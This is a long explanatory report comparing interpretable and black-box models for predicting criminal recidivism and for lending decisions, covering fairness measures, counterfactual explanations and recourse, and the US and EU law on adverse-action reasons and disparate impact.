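Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, made this comparison using data on 1,954 defendants in Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. They predicted six categories of reoffending, such as violent or drug crime, within six months and within two years. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives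 an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best interpretable model came within 2.6 percentage points of the best black box on every task in Florida and within 1.5 points on every task in Kentucky. The interpretable models also generally outperformed COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points table that many American courts use.

But the interpretable models that came closest in accuracy were harder to read than the simplest one. Additive Stumps used 28 yes-or-no conditions to predict general reoffending in Kentucky. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which lost almost no accuracy on that task, can use every feature in the data and draws a curve for each, so reading it takes a page of charts. The simplest model for the same task, from a program called RiskSLIM, gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and another for at least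 five. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean a 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% chance of reoffending. A judge could memorise this model, but its AUC was about 0.04 lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's (0.71 against 0.75 for white defendants).

Moving a model to another place usually reduced its accuracy more than making it interpretable did. When Wang and colleagues trained models in Kentucky and tested them in Florida, the black boxes lost 3.5 to 6.0 points of AUC on general reoffending over two years. When they trained in Florida and tested in Kentucky, the black boxes lost 5.1 to 8.6 points and the interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. Part of this loss may arise because the researchers counted any new charge in Florida but only charges that led to a conviction in Kentucky. The interpretable models at least suggest where the two places differ, since nearly all the Florida points tables included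 age and none of the Kentucky ones did.

Wang and colleagues didn't run their fairness tests on the black boxes, so their results can't show whether choosing an interpretable model makes predictions more or less fair. Their two interpretable models were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants in Kentucky, and ranked defendants about equally well within each group. They chose not to compare error rates, which were the basis of ProPublica's complaint.

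Rudin co-wrote that study, so independent evidence is valuable. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, trained eight models on records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, 58% of whom reoffended within three years. The table shows five of them. The first two are interpretable, at least in principle. LASSO is a weighted sum that drops or shrinks less useful features, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The fourth column divides the share of Black non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend by the share for white non-reoffenders. The last two columns average six such comparisons, where 0 means no difference between groups.

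| Model | Accuracy | AUC | False positives, Black ÷ white | Average disparity, race | Average disparity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 69% | 0.74 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| LASSO | 71% | 0.77 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Neural network | 71% | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 73% | 0.79 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| XGBoost | 74% | 0.81 | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

XGBoost was the most accurate model, with correct predictions for about 230 more of the 7,807 people in the test set than LASSO. This is a larger loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model than Wang and colleagues found, although Ingram and colleagues did not try newer interpretable methods such as the Explainable Boosting Machine. Their decision tree also had 64 endpoints, which would be hard for anyone to follow.

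Ingram and colleagues conclude that the more accurate and less interpretable models tended to be less fair, but the evidence for this is thin. XGBoost and LASSO had the same average disparity for gender and differed by only 0.03 for race. The random forest had the same average racial disparity as LASSO, a lower gender disparity and higher accuracy. The gender averages are also partly an artefact, because one of the six comparisons uses the number of people predicted to reoffend instead of the rate. Only 12% of the parolees were women, so every model looks very unequal on that comparison.

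Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, appears to have used the same government data but reports about ten times as many records. He found a much larger difference in accuracy, with 65.6% for logistic regression and 73.7% for boosted trees. The simplicity of logistic regression probably doesn't explain most of this gap, because another linear method in his study reached 71.5%, and Ingram and colleagues' LASSO reached 71%.

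In Joshi's results, which model is fairer depends on the definition of fairness. Logistic regression had a smaller demographic parity gap between Black and white people, at 2.3 points against 4.7 for boosting. But boosting had a smaller gap between the two groups in how often favourable predictions were right, at 1.2 points against 5.0.

### Why a simple model may be as good

Rudin attributes the small differences in accuracy to the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well. Nobody can predict reoffending very accurately, and the records are limited, so many different models come close to the best achievable result. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. It may also include one with smaller differences between groups, so the idea matters to anyone looking for a less discriminatory model.

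This argument suggests that the simple model probably exists, but it does not show how to find it. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and that building a good interpretable model takes more expertise than training a black box. She bases the argument partly on the observation that very different methods often perform similarly, so it is less persuasive where one method clearly performs better.

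Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested the idea on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They identified which of 17,542 releases were followed by a return to prison, and trained new models on about 17 times as much data as the existing tool was trained on. One was a points table in which progress in rehabilitation could lower a person's score but never raise it. Another was CatBoost, a black-box model made of boosted decision trees, which outside auditors had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement.

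The table shows results for 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. The last column compares groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Largest group gap in wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
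| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Points table | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from 78 points tables | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

The points table predicted about as well as CatBoost and had a much smaller gap between groups. In the training data, however, its gap was larger (30.1 points, against 17.8 for CatBoost), so the smaller gap can't be attributed to simplicity.

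### When equally good models disagree

The same argument implies that if many equally accurate models give different answers about a particular prisoner, that prisoner's result depends on which model the prison service happened to choose. Two models that each misclassify 30 of the same 100 people could disagree about as few as 0 people, if they make the same mistakes, or as many as 60, if none of their mistakes overlap.

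To see how often this happens, Singh and Castillo collected 78 points tables that were nearly as accurate as the best one they had found and had similarly small gaps between groups. The tables gave quite different weights to the same features, but any two gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. Most of the people who got differing predictions had scores close to the cut-off.

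This is much better than the worst case, but more than 500 of the 1,881 people could still have received a different prediction from an equally defensible table. The result may also be unusually favourable, because all 78 tables had the same form and followed the same restrictions on how rehabilitation affects the score. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found more disagreement.

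Publishing one of these tables would let a prisoner check the arithmetic, but she wouldn't learn that another table would have rated her low risk. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 tables, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. As the last row of the table above shows, this policy wrongly flags far fewer people than a single points table, but it raises the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. It also makes scores harder to check, because although each score still comes from one readable table, anyone who wants to confirm that it is the lowest has to work through all 78.

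### Can simplicity itself cause unfairness?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) make a theoretical case against simple models in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. A simple model, in their sense, sorts people into categories using only some of their features and gives everyone in a category the same score, equal to the category's true average. Short decision trees and models that leave out features work this way.

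Their main example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose that applicants with strong essays have a true quality of 10 and those with weak essays have a true quality of 5. There are 100 applicants in an advantaged group, A, and 100 in a disadvantaged group, D. Sixty applicants in A and 30 in D have strong essays. The college admits 100 people and chooses at random among applicants with equal scores.

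| How the college ranks applicants | Average quality of those admitted | Number admitted from D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays | 7.25 | 50 |
| Ignores essays and puts group A first | 8.0 | 0 |
| Puts D applicants with strong essays first, then ignores essays | 7.7 | 59 |
| Ranks everyone by essay | 9.5 | 36 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results:

- *A better rule always exists.* For every simple rule, some more complex rule is at least as good on both quality and the share admitted from D, however many people the college admits, and strictly better on both for some number of places. Here, the third row beats the first.
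- *Simplifying creates a reason to discriminate.* A college that reads every essay learns nothing more from an applicant's group. Once it ignores essays, group membership becomes a clue to essay quality. A college that cares only about quality then has a reason to put group A first, as in the second row.

A field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, fits the second result. After some American jurisdictions barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly. Employers may have begun to use race as a substitute for the missing information.

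The proofs rely on strong assumptions. Two people with identical features must have the same true quality regardless of their group, and D's share of applicants must fall as quality rises. The comparison also assumes that someone knows the true quality for each combination of features, and that no two combinations have exactly the same quality.

The first result guarantees that a better rule exists, but not that a black box trained for accuracy will be that rule. In the example, the most accurate ranking admits only 36 people from D, fewer than the college would admit if it ignored essays. The rule that improves on both counts must treat applicants differently by group. If the groups were races, that might be disparate treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups could instead reflect something like geographic disadvantage, which colleges are often allowed to consider, and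 that lawmakers need to know the downsides of banning the use of group membership.

The theorem doesn't contradict Rudin's findings, because it is about how simple models differ from the truth, and she compares them with other models that learn from limited data. Black boxes also simplify. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that machine-learning methods routinely merge small categories to avoid learning accidental patterns, which in principle has the same drawbacks. When a points table and a black box predict equally well, the theorem gives no reason to expect the black box to be fairer. It is more useful as a warning about dropping features. For example, a model that counts arrests but ignores steady employment may hurt defendants from a disadvantaged group who have steady jobs, and may give a judge a reason to fall back on stereotypes.

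### Readable decisions for some people only

A court might compromise by using a simple model for easy cases and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studies such hybrid models. In one example, which earlier researchers trained on the COMPAS data, simple rules predict no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with at most three prior crimes, and reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest makes the predictions for everyone else, including everyone under 24.

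Jabbar Zare and colleagues used four methods to train thousands of hybrid models on court, income and employment data. These models apply readable rules to some cases and a black box to the rest. The researchers measured how much the share of people whose decisions came from the rules differed between groups. The differences tended to be largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of cases. In several settings, some hybrids used the rules for nearly everyone in one group and the black box for nearly everyone in another. In the COMPAS results they examine most closely, Black defendants generally got decisions from the rules less often than other groups.

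This disparity matters even if both parts of the hybrid are equally accurate, because a defendant in the black-box part cannot check the reasoning or spot a wrong input. The researchers reduced it by rejecting any set of rules that produced a gap of more than 5 percentage points in the training data. The gaps also shrank on new data, with little change in accuracy and only slightly longer rule lists. However, the constraint did not make individual assignments less arbitrary, since equally accurate hybrids still gave readable decisions to different people. A court has little reason to use a hybrid where a fully interpretable model predicts as well as a black box.

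### What a readable model cannot repair

A points table shows that three prior arrests add two points, but not whether police made those arrests because the defendant committed more crimes or because officers patrolled their neighbourhood more heavily. The outcome the model predicts can also reflect heavier policing rather than more crime.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. Even a transparent model that fits these records will rate the first group as 1.5 times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If a developer forces the model to give both groups the same average risk, it will predict actual reoffending more accurately, even though it will look less accurate when tested on the arrest records.

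Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this kind of reasoning to argue that researchers have overstated how much fairness reduces accuracy. The argument is sound where policing causes the difference in recorded rates, but it is hard to know how much of the difference policing causes. They acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That makes it hard to justify treating the recorded difference as real, and equally hard to show that equal scores would be closer to the truth. The same uncertainty affects every accuracy figure above, whether the model is simple or complex.

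Choosing a different outcome can help. Wang and colleagues counted only charges that led to a conviction in Kentucky, and Singh and Castillo counted only returns to prison on a new sentence. Both choices exclude arrests that never led to a conviction, but they still miss crimes that police did not detect.

Making a model transparent also doesn't determine how judges use it. The PSA is a published points table, but Wang and colleagues cite research by Stevenson (2018) suggesting that racial disparity in pretrial release grew in Kentucky after courts adopted it. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. But judges in different counties responded to the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more across the state.

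## What does an explanation give a rejected loan applicant, and what does the law require?

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know why the lender said no and what would change its answer. American refusal letters address the first question by listing reasons, and counterfactual explanations address the second. Neither shows whether the lender refuses people in the applicant's group more often than others, because that requires comparing many decisions. Since 2025, American regulators have left the duty to give reasons mostly unchanged but have removed the main federal rule against unequal outcomes in ordinary lending.

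### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 5 for every year of credit history, and subtracts 3 for every $1,000 of debt. It approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant earns $40,000, has two years of credit history and owes $12,000. She scores 80 + 10 − 36 = 54, so the lender rejects her.

To pick out the main reasons, the lender has to compare her points with those of other applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), accepts at least two ways of doing this. The lender can look for the factors on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The averages in this table are made up.

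| | Her points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 72 | +8 | 100 | −20 |
| Debt | −36 | −24 | −12 | −30 | −6 |
| Credit history | 10 | 14 | −4 | 15 | −5 |
| Total | 54 | 62 | −8 | 85 | −31 |

Under the first comparison, debt is the main reason for the rejection and her income counts in her favour. Under the second, income is the main reason. Both explanations are accurate and legally acceptable, but the first would lead her to reduce her debt and the second to raise her income. Neither shows how large a change would have been enough for approval.

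A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender would have approved the applicant if her debt had been $2,000 lower, because that would have added 6 points to her score. This explanation doesn't depend on any average, but other counterfactuals are also true. The lender would also have approved her with either an extra $3,000 of income or another 1.2 years of credit history.

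Wachter and colleagues choose between such options by searching for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's score, y is the score she needs, and d measures how far x′ is from the real applicant x. Raising λ forces the score closer to 60. To calculate d, they divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies, and add up the results. If the deviations are $10,000 for income, $4,000 for debt and two years for credit history, the three options have distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The method would therefore select the first option, earning $3,000 more.

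Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. A list of reasons can be enough to contest a decision. If a rejected applicant's letter lists her debt as a reason, and half of that debt belongs to someone with the same name, she knows what to dispute. A counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to approval, is more useful if the records are right.

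### Can she act on it?

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can control. A counterfactual that requires someone to be five years younger doesn't qualify. The method takes a model that is a weighted sum, like the one above, and limits how each feature can change. For example, age can't change, and credit history can only get longer. An optimisation program then finds the easiest change that wins approval, or proves that none exists.

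That proof matters because a lender can give a refused applicant good reasons even when nothing she could do would get her approved. Before using the model, the lender can run the method on a whole population to see how many people are in that position. If the model is a black box, a search may fail to find a way to get approved only because the program didn't check enough possibilities.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that even feasible-looking advice takes a lot for granted. They identify four assumptions, all of which could catch out the applicant above:

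- *A change in a feature corresponds to an action.* To earn $3,000 more, she may have to change jobs. If the model also rewards time with the same employer, her score could fall.
- *The data show how hard each change is.* The search preferred the pay rise only because incomes vary a lot between applicants, which says little about whether she can get one.
- *The features matter only to this decision.* Paying off $2,000 might mean emptying her emergency savings or putting off medical treatment.
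- *The model is stable, moves in one direction and gives a yes or no.* The lender might raise the cut-off to 65 while she is paying off the debt. Under some models, paying off too much could also lower her score, and approval could come with a higher interest rate than she expected.

The last of these seems the most serious, because she could do exactly what the lender told her and still be refused. A lender could fix this by promising to honour the counterfactual for, say, a year, but it would have to accept some risk that its old model was wrong.

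Features can also affect one another. Suppose she gets a raise of only $2,000 and uses half of it to reduce her debt. She gains 4 points from income and 3 from debt, which is enough. A search that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed would miss this. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) make the general point in *Algorithmic Recourse* and propose using a causal model to recommend actions. But the lender then needs to know the causal relations, and it usually has only correlations.

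### The same advice can cost one group more

Two rejected applicants who are each 6 points short of approval might both be advised to pay off $2,000. If one can spare $200 a month and the other $50, the first needs ten months and the second more than three years. Where such differences correlate with race or sex, identical explanations put a heavier burden on one group, and measuring the distance to approval in dollars misses this.

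Equal approval rates don't guarantee equal recourse. A lender could approve 60% of each group while its rejected applicants averaged 54 points in group A and 42 in group B. On average, those in A would need to cut their debt by $2,000 and those in B by $6,000. Ustun and colleagues used their method to compare how difficult recourse was for men and women in a German credit dataset. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to make the average distance to approval similar between groups.

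It isn't obvious that a lender should equalise this distance. If refused applicants in group B have larger debts, the difference may reflect a real difference in risk. The difference still seems worth measuring, because it can exist even when the parity gap is zero.

### Which reasons should the lender give?

A lender that uses a points table only has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. A lender that uses a black box also has to choose an explanation method, and the methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, among them LIME and SHAP, on several datasets, including one of German credit records. They measured how many of the top features two methods shared, and whether the methods gave those features the same order and the same sign. For example, if one refusal letter listed "debt,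 credit history" and another listed "income, debt", the letters would share one of their two reasons, debt, but rank it differently.

The methods frequently disagreed. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work, and found that practitioners tended to resolve them with ad hoc rules, such as trusting the method they knew best. This is worrying for refusal letters, where the choice of method can determine the official reason. The disagreement does not show that all the methods are wrong, because two lists can differ when they are answers to different questions, as in the points table.

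The most relevant test on realistic lending models comes from FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, and researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), Blattner, Stark and Spiess evaluated open-source tools and seven companies' products on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified features connected with the refusals, even for complex models. No tool was best at everything, and results depended on how people used the tools. These findings are more encouraging for lenders than those of Krishna and colleagues, but a regulator would still have to ask which tool a lender used and how the lender had checked it.

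An interpretable model avoids most of this problem. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit and challenged researchers to explain a black box trained on them. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) built an interpretable model instead. It groups the features into ten smaller scores, such as one for missed payments, and combines these into an overall risk. They report that it was as accurate as black-box neural networks on the same data.

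This result comes from one dataset with fewer than 30 features, most of them summaries that credit experts had already designed. Lenders who use thousands of raw variables, such as individual bank transactions, may find a larger difference. Still, the result is consistent with those on recidivism, where interpretable models came close to the best black boxes.

### The American duty to give reasons

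ECOA entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. It must give the principal reasons, and these must relate to factors it actually used. The commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" can be a complete answer.

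In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main regulator, applied this to machine learning. Its Circular 2022-03 said that lenders could not use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form when that was not the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025.

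The withdrawal did not change the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the bureau's 2026 amendments left the section on refusal notices untouched. Nothing in that section excuses a lender because its model is complicated. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's public statement of this, and a lender might reasonably conclude that enforcement has become less likely.

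Lenders must give accurate reasons for a rejection, so they have a practical argument for using interpretable models. If a feature attribution identifies the wrong feature, the rejection letter will contain a false reason.

### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a practice that burdened one group more than others if the practice met a legitimate business need and no less disparate alternative could reasonably meet that need equally well.

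The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed this test. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for it. Neutral criteria can still be unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

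The legal dispute is mostly about wording. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Court has found such language in the statutes on employment and housing. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the bureau reads that phrase as referring only to the lender's reason for acting.

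Opponents rely more on history. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. Regulators followed that reading for nearly 50 years. NCLC adds that Congress amended the law many times without rejecting that reading, and argues that the law's text also supports disparate-impact claims.

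The outcome may depend on how much weight judges give to legislative history, because the bureau seems to have the better argument from the statute's text alone, while its opponents have a much better one from what Congress said it was doing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a consumer finance law blog, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau. But courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a court to reject the bureau's view.

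The CFPB also worries that, to avoid disparate-impact liability, lenders will take race or sex into account when they design their policies and will avoid cheaper or more innovative methods whose effects they can't predict. It mentions doubts about whether this liability is constitutional but doesn't decide the question. An industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people of any group.

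Many opponents replied that impact liability is an important tool for finding discrimination in complex AI-driven systems. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing the bureau, says ending it increases the risk from lenders' algorithms. In the earlier postcode example, the gap could arise without anyone at the lender intending it, so a rule against intentional discrimination would not apply.

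The incentive argument works reasonably well where a model wrongly refuses people who would have repaid, because the lender misses out on the profit from their loans. It is much weaker when two models are equally profitable and one refuses fewer people from a protected group. The lender then has no financial reason to choose the fairer model, or even to look for it.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

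The old test covered this case through what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and 5% of approved borrowers default. Its data scientists find a second model that approves 60% of A and 51% of B, with the same default rate. A third approves 60% and 57%, but 6.5% default. Under the old wording, the lender would have had trouble defending the first model once it knew about the second. It could have rejected the third because it doesn't meet the business need as well.

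Such alternatives often exist because many different models predict about equally well. A lender can look for them by dropping or replacing features, changing the training settings, or adding a penalty for unequal approval rates, then comparing the resulting models on accuracy and disparity.

Blattner and colleagues found that strategies such as removing the features that an attribution method identifies as contributing most to the gap did poorly. Automated searches over many models gave lenders better combinations of accuracy and fairness. This is consistent with the earlier census experiment, in which a model that stopped using sex relied on proxies for it instead.

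Interpretable models have an advantage in the search for less discriminatory alternatives. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method for models that are weighted sums. It either finds a model with a smaller disparity that still meets set performance limits, or certifies that no such model of that type exists. A lender could use the certificate as a defence, and a plaintiff could use a successful search as evidence. Such a certificate would be very hard to get for a large neural network.

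The search has three weaknesses. Lenders observe repayment only for people they approved, so they have to estimate how the additional borrowers from group B would behave. Trying hundreds of models on one set of records will also turn up some whose small gap is partly luck, so the lender should check its choice on new applicants. Finally, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Upstart, an American online lender, had agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. In its final report, in 2024, the firm said that it and Upstart could not agree on whether the accuracy lost by a less discriminatory model was acceptable.

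The bureau's worry about race-conscious decisions also applies here. The chosen model need not use race to score applicants, but the lender picked it partly for its effect on racial groups. Supporters see this as ordinary quality control because the lender applies one rule to everybody, while critics say the lender still took race into account when it chose the model. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters legally remains unsettled.

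### Lawsuits and state law

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding less discriminatory models, so it also has a commercial interest. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October. Lenders have to follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

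American lenders can still be liable for disparate impact. Mortgages fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court has held to cover disparate impact. NCLC notes that this remains true even though the housing department has proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Some states have their own laws for other kinds of credit. Greenberg Traurig reports that on the day the bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

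Steptoe, another law firm, points to disparate-impact rules that New Jersey adopted in December 2025 and to a settlement with a student lender that Massachusetts announced in July 2025. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the lender's AI models could disproportionately harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One of the inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college. This is a real case of a college acting as a proxy, which participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment struggled to recognise. An applicant who learned that her college had counted against her would not have known from that alone which groups it affected most.

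Colorado has gone furthest in separating the duty to explain decisions from the duty to prevent discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces that Act from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group.

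It keeps several duties towards people who are refused a loan or receive another adverse outcome when automated technology materially influenced the decision. Within 30 days, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also tell the person how to request more information, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

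The Colorado law requires that the reviewer have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, but it doesn't expressly require the company to give those factors to the applicant. A refused borrower will usually get them anyway from her ECOA notice, which the lender can also use to satisfy the Colorado law if it contains everything the state requires. Someone refused a job or a flat may get only the description. The attorney general had to write more detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and those could narrow the difference.

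Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The duties may also go unenforced for a time after they take effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 Act and requested an injunction. As of May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the attorney general was under a court order not to enforce the Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations up to 14 days after the ruling on that request.

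Under the new law, developers and the companies using their systems can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and using automated technology is no defence. The difference is that nobody has to look for discrimination in advance, so a refused applicant or the state has to discover it afterwards.

### What European applicants can ask for

In the EU, the strongest right to an explanation comes from a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what this meant in practice.

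The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh both sides' interests.

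The word "actually" matters for post-hoc explanations because a surrogate that copies 90% of a black box's decisions describes principles that the company did not apply, though the court did not consider surrogates. A counterfactual that the company has checked against the real model is true, but it may reveal little about the procedure, so it probably wouldn't satisfy the ruling on its own.

The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions. In 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so a lender can't easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign the refusal. If the employee has real influence over the decision, the applicant may need to rely on a different right.

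Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*) would let a rejected loan applicant ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring of individuals. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

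It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act gives it a start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and control high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, without amending Article 86. The article is therefore formally in force, but it depends on a category whose defining rules do not yet apply. An applicant could still argue that Article 86 applies because the Act's list of high-risk uses already names credit scoring.

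Another amended provision, Article 111, gives the lender a stronger argument. Under this article, the Act applies to high-risk systems that entered service before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86, so an applicant could not use Article 86 against any credit model in service today. A private lender that kept its old model largely unchanged could avoid Article 86 even after December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A court might decide that the legislators never meant to delay an individual right in this way, but until then an applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR.

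The postponement also delays until December 2027 the Act's requirement that developers of high-risk systems look for and correct bias in their data. The regulation that postponed this requirement does, however, make voluntary testing easier by allowing more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Older EU directives already prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to services. Indirect discrimination is similar to disparate impact. A European lender can therefore be liable for an unjustified gap between groups even if the AI Act did not specifically require it to look for one.

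### Reasons without tests

The postcode lender shows the limits of a duty to explain on its own. With 100 applicants in each group, it refuses 20 people in A and 70 in B. It could send all 90 the same letter, saying that they live outside postcode 1, and every letter would be true. It could also truthfully tell them that it would have approved them if they lived in postcode 1. No applicant could tell from her letter that the lender had refused more people in B than in A.

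The letters would still be useful. An applicant whose recorded address was wrong could have it corrected, and one who thought it unreasonable to judge borrowers by postcode would know what to object to. A regulator who saw the reason might also suspect redlining and ask for the approval rates.

Testing outcomes has the opposite weakness, because comparing averages cannot reveal a mistake about one applicant. A lender with identical approval rates in both groups could still refuse someone because of a stranger's debt. The two duties address different mistakes, so meeting the first does not replace meeting the second.

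American lenders can keep testing voluntarily, and many still have reason to under state law and the Fair Housing Act. But outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars them from asking applicants about race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Some commenters on the 2026 rule asked the bureau to clarify whether lenders can legally use these estimates to check their own compliance.

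## What do explanations cost in privacy, secrecy and resistance to gaming?

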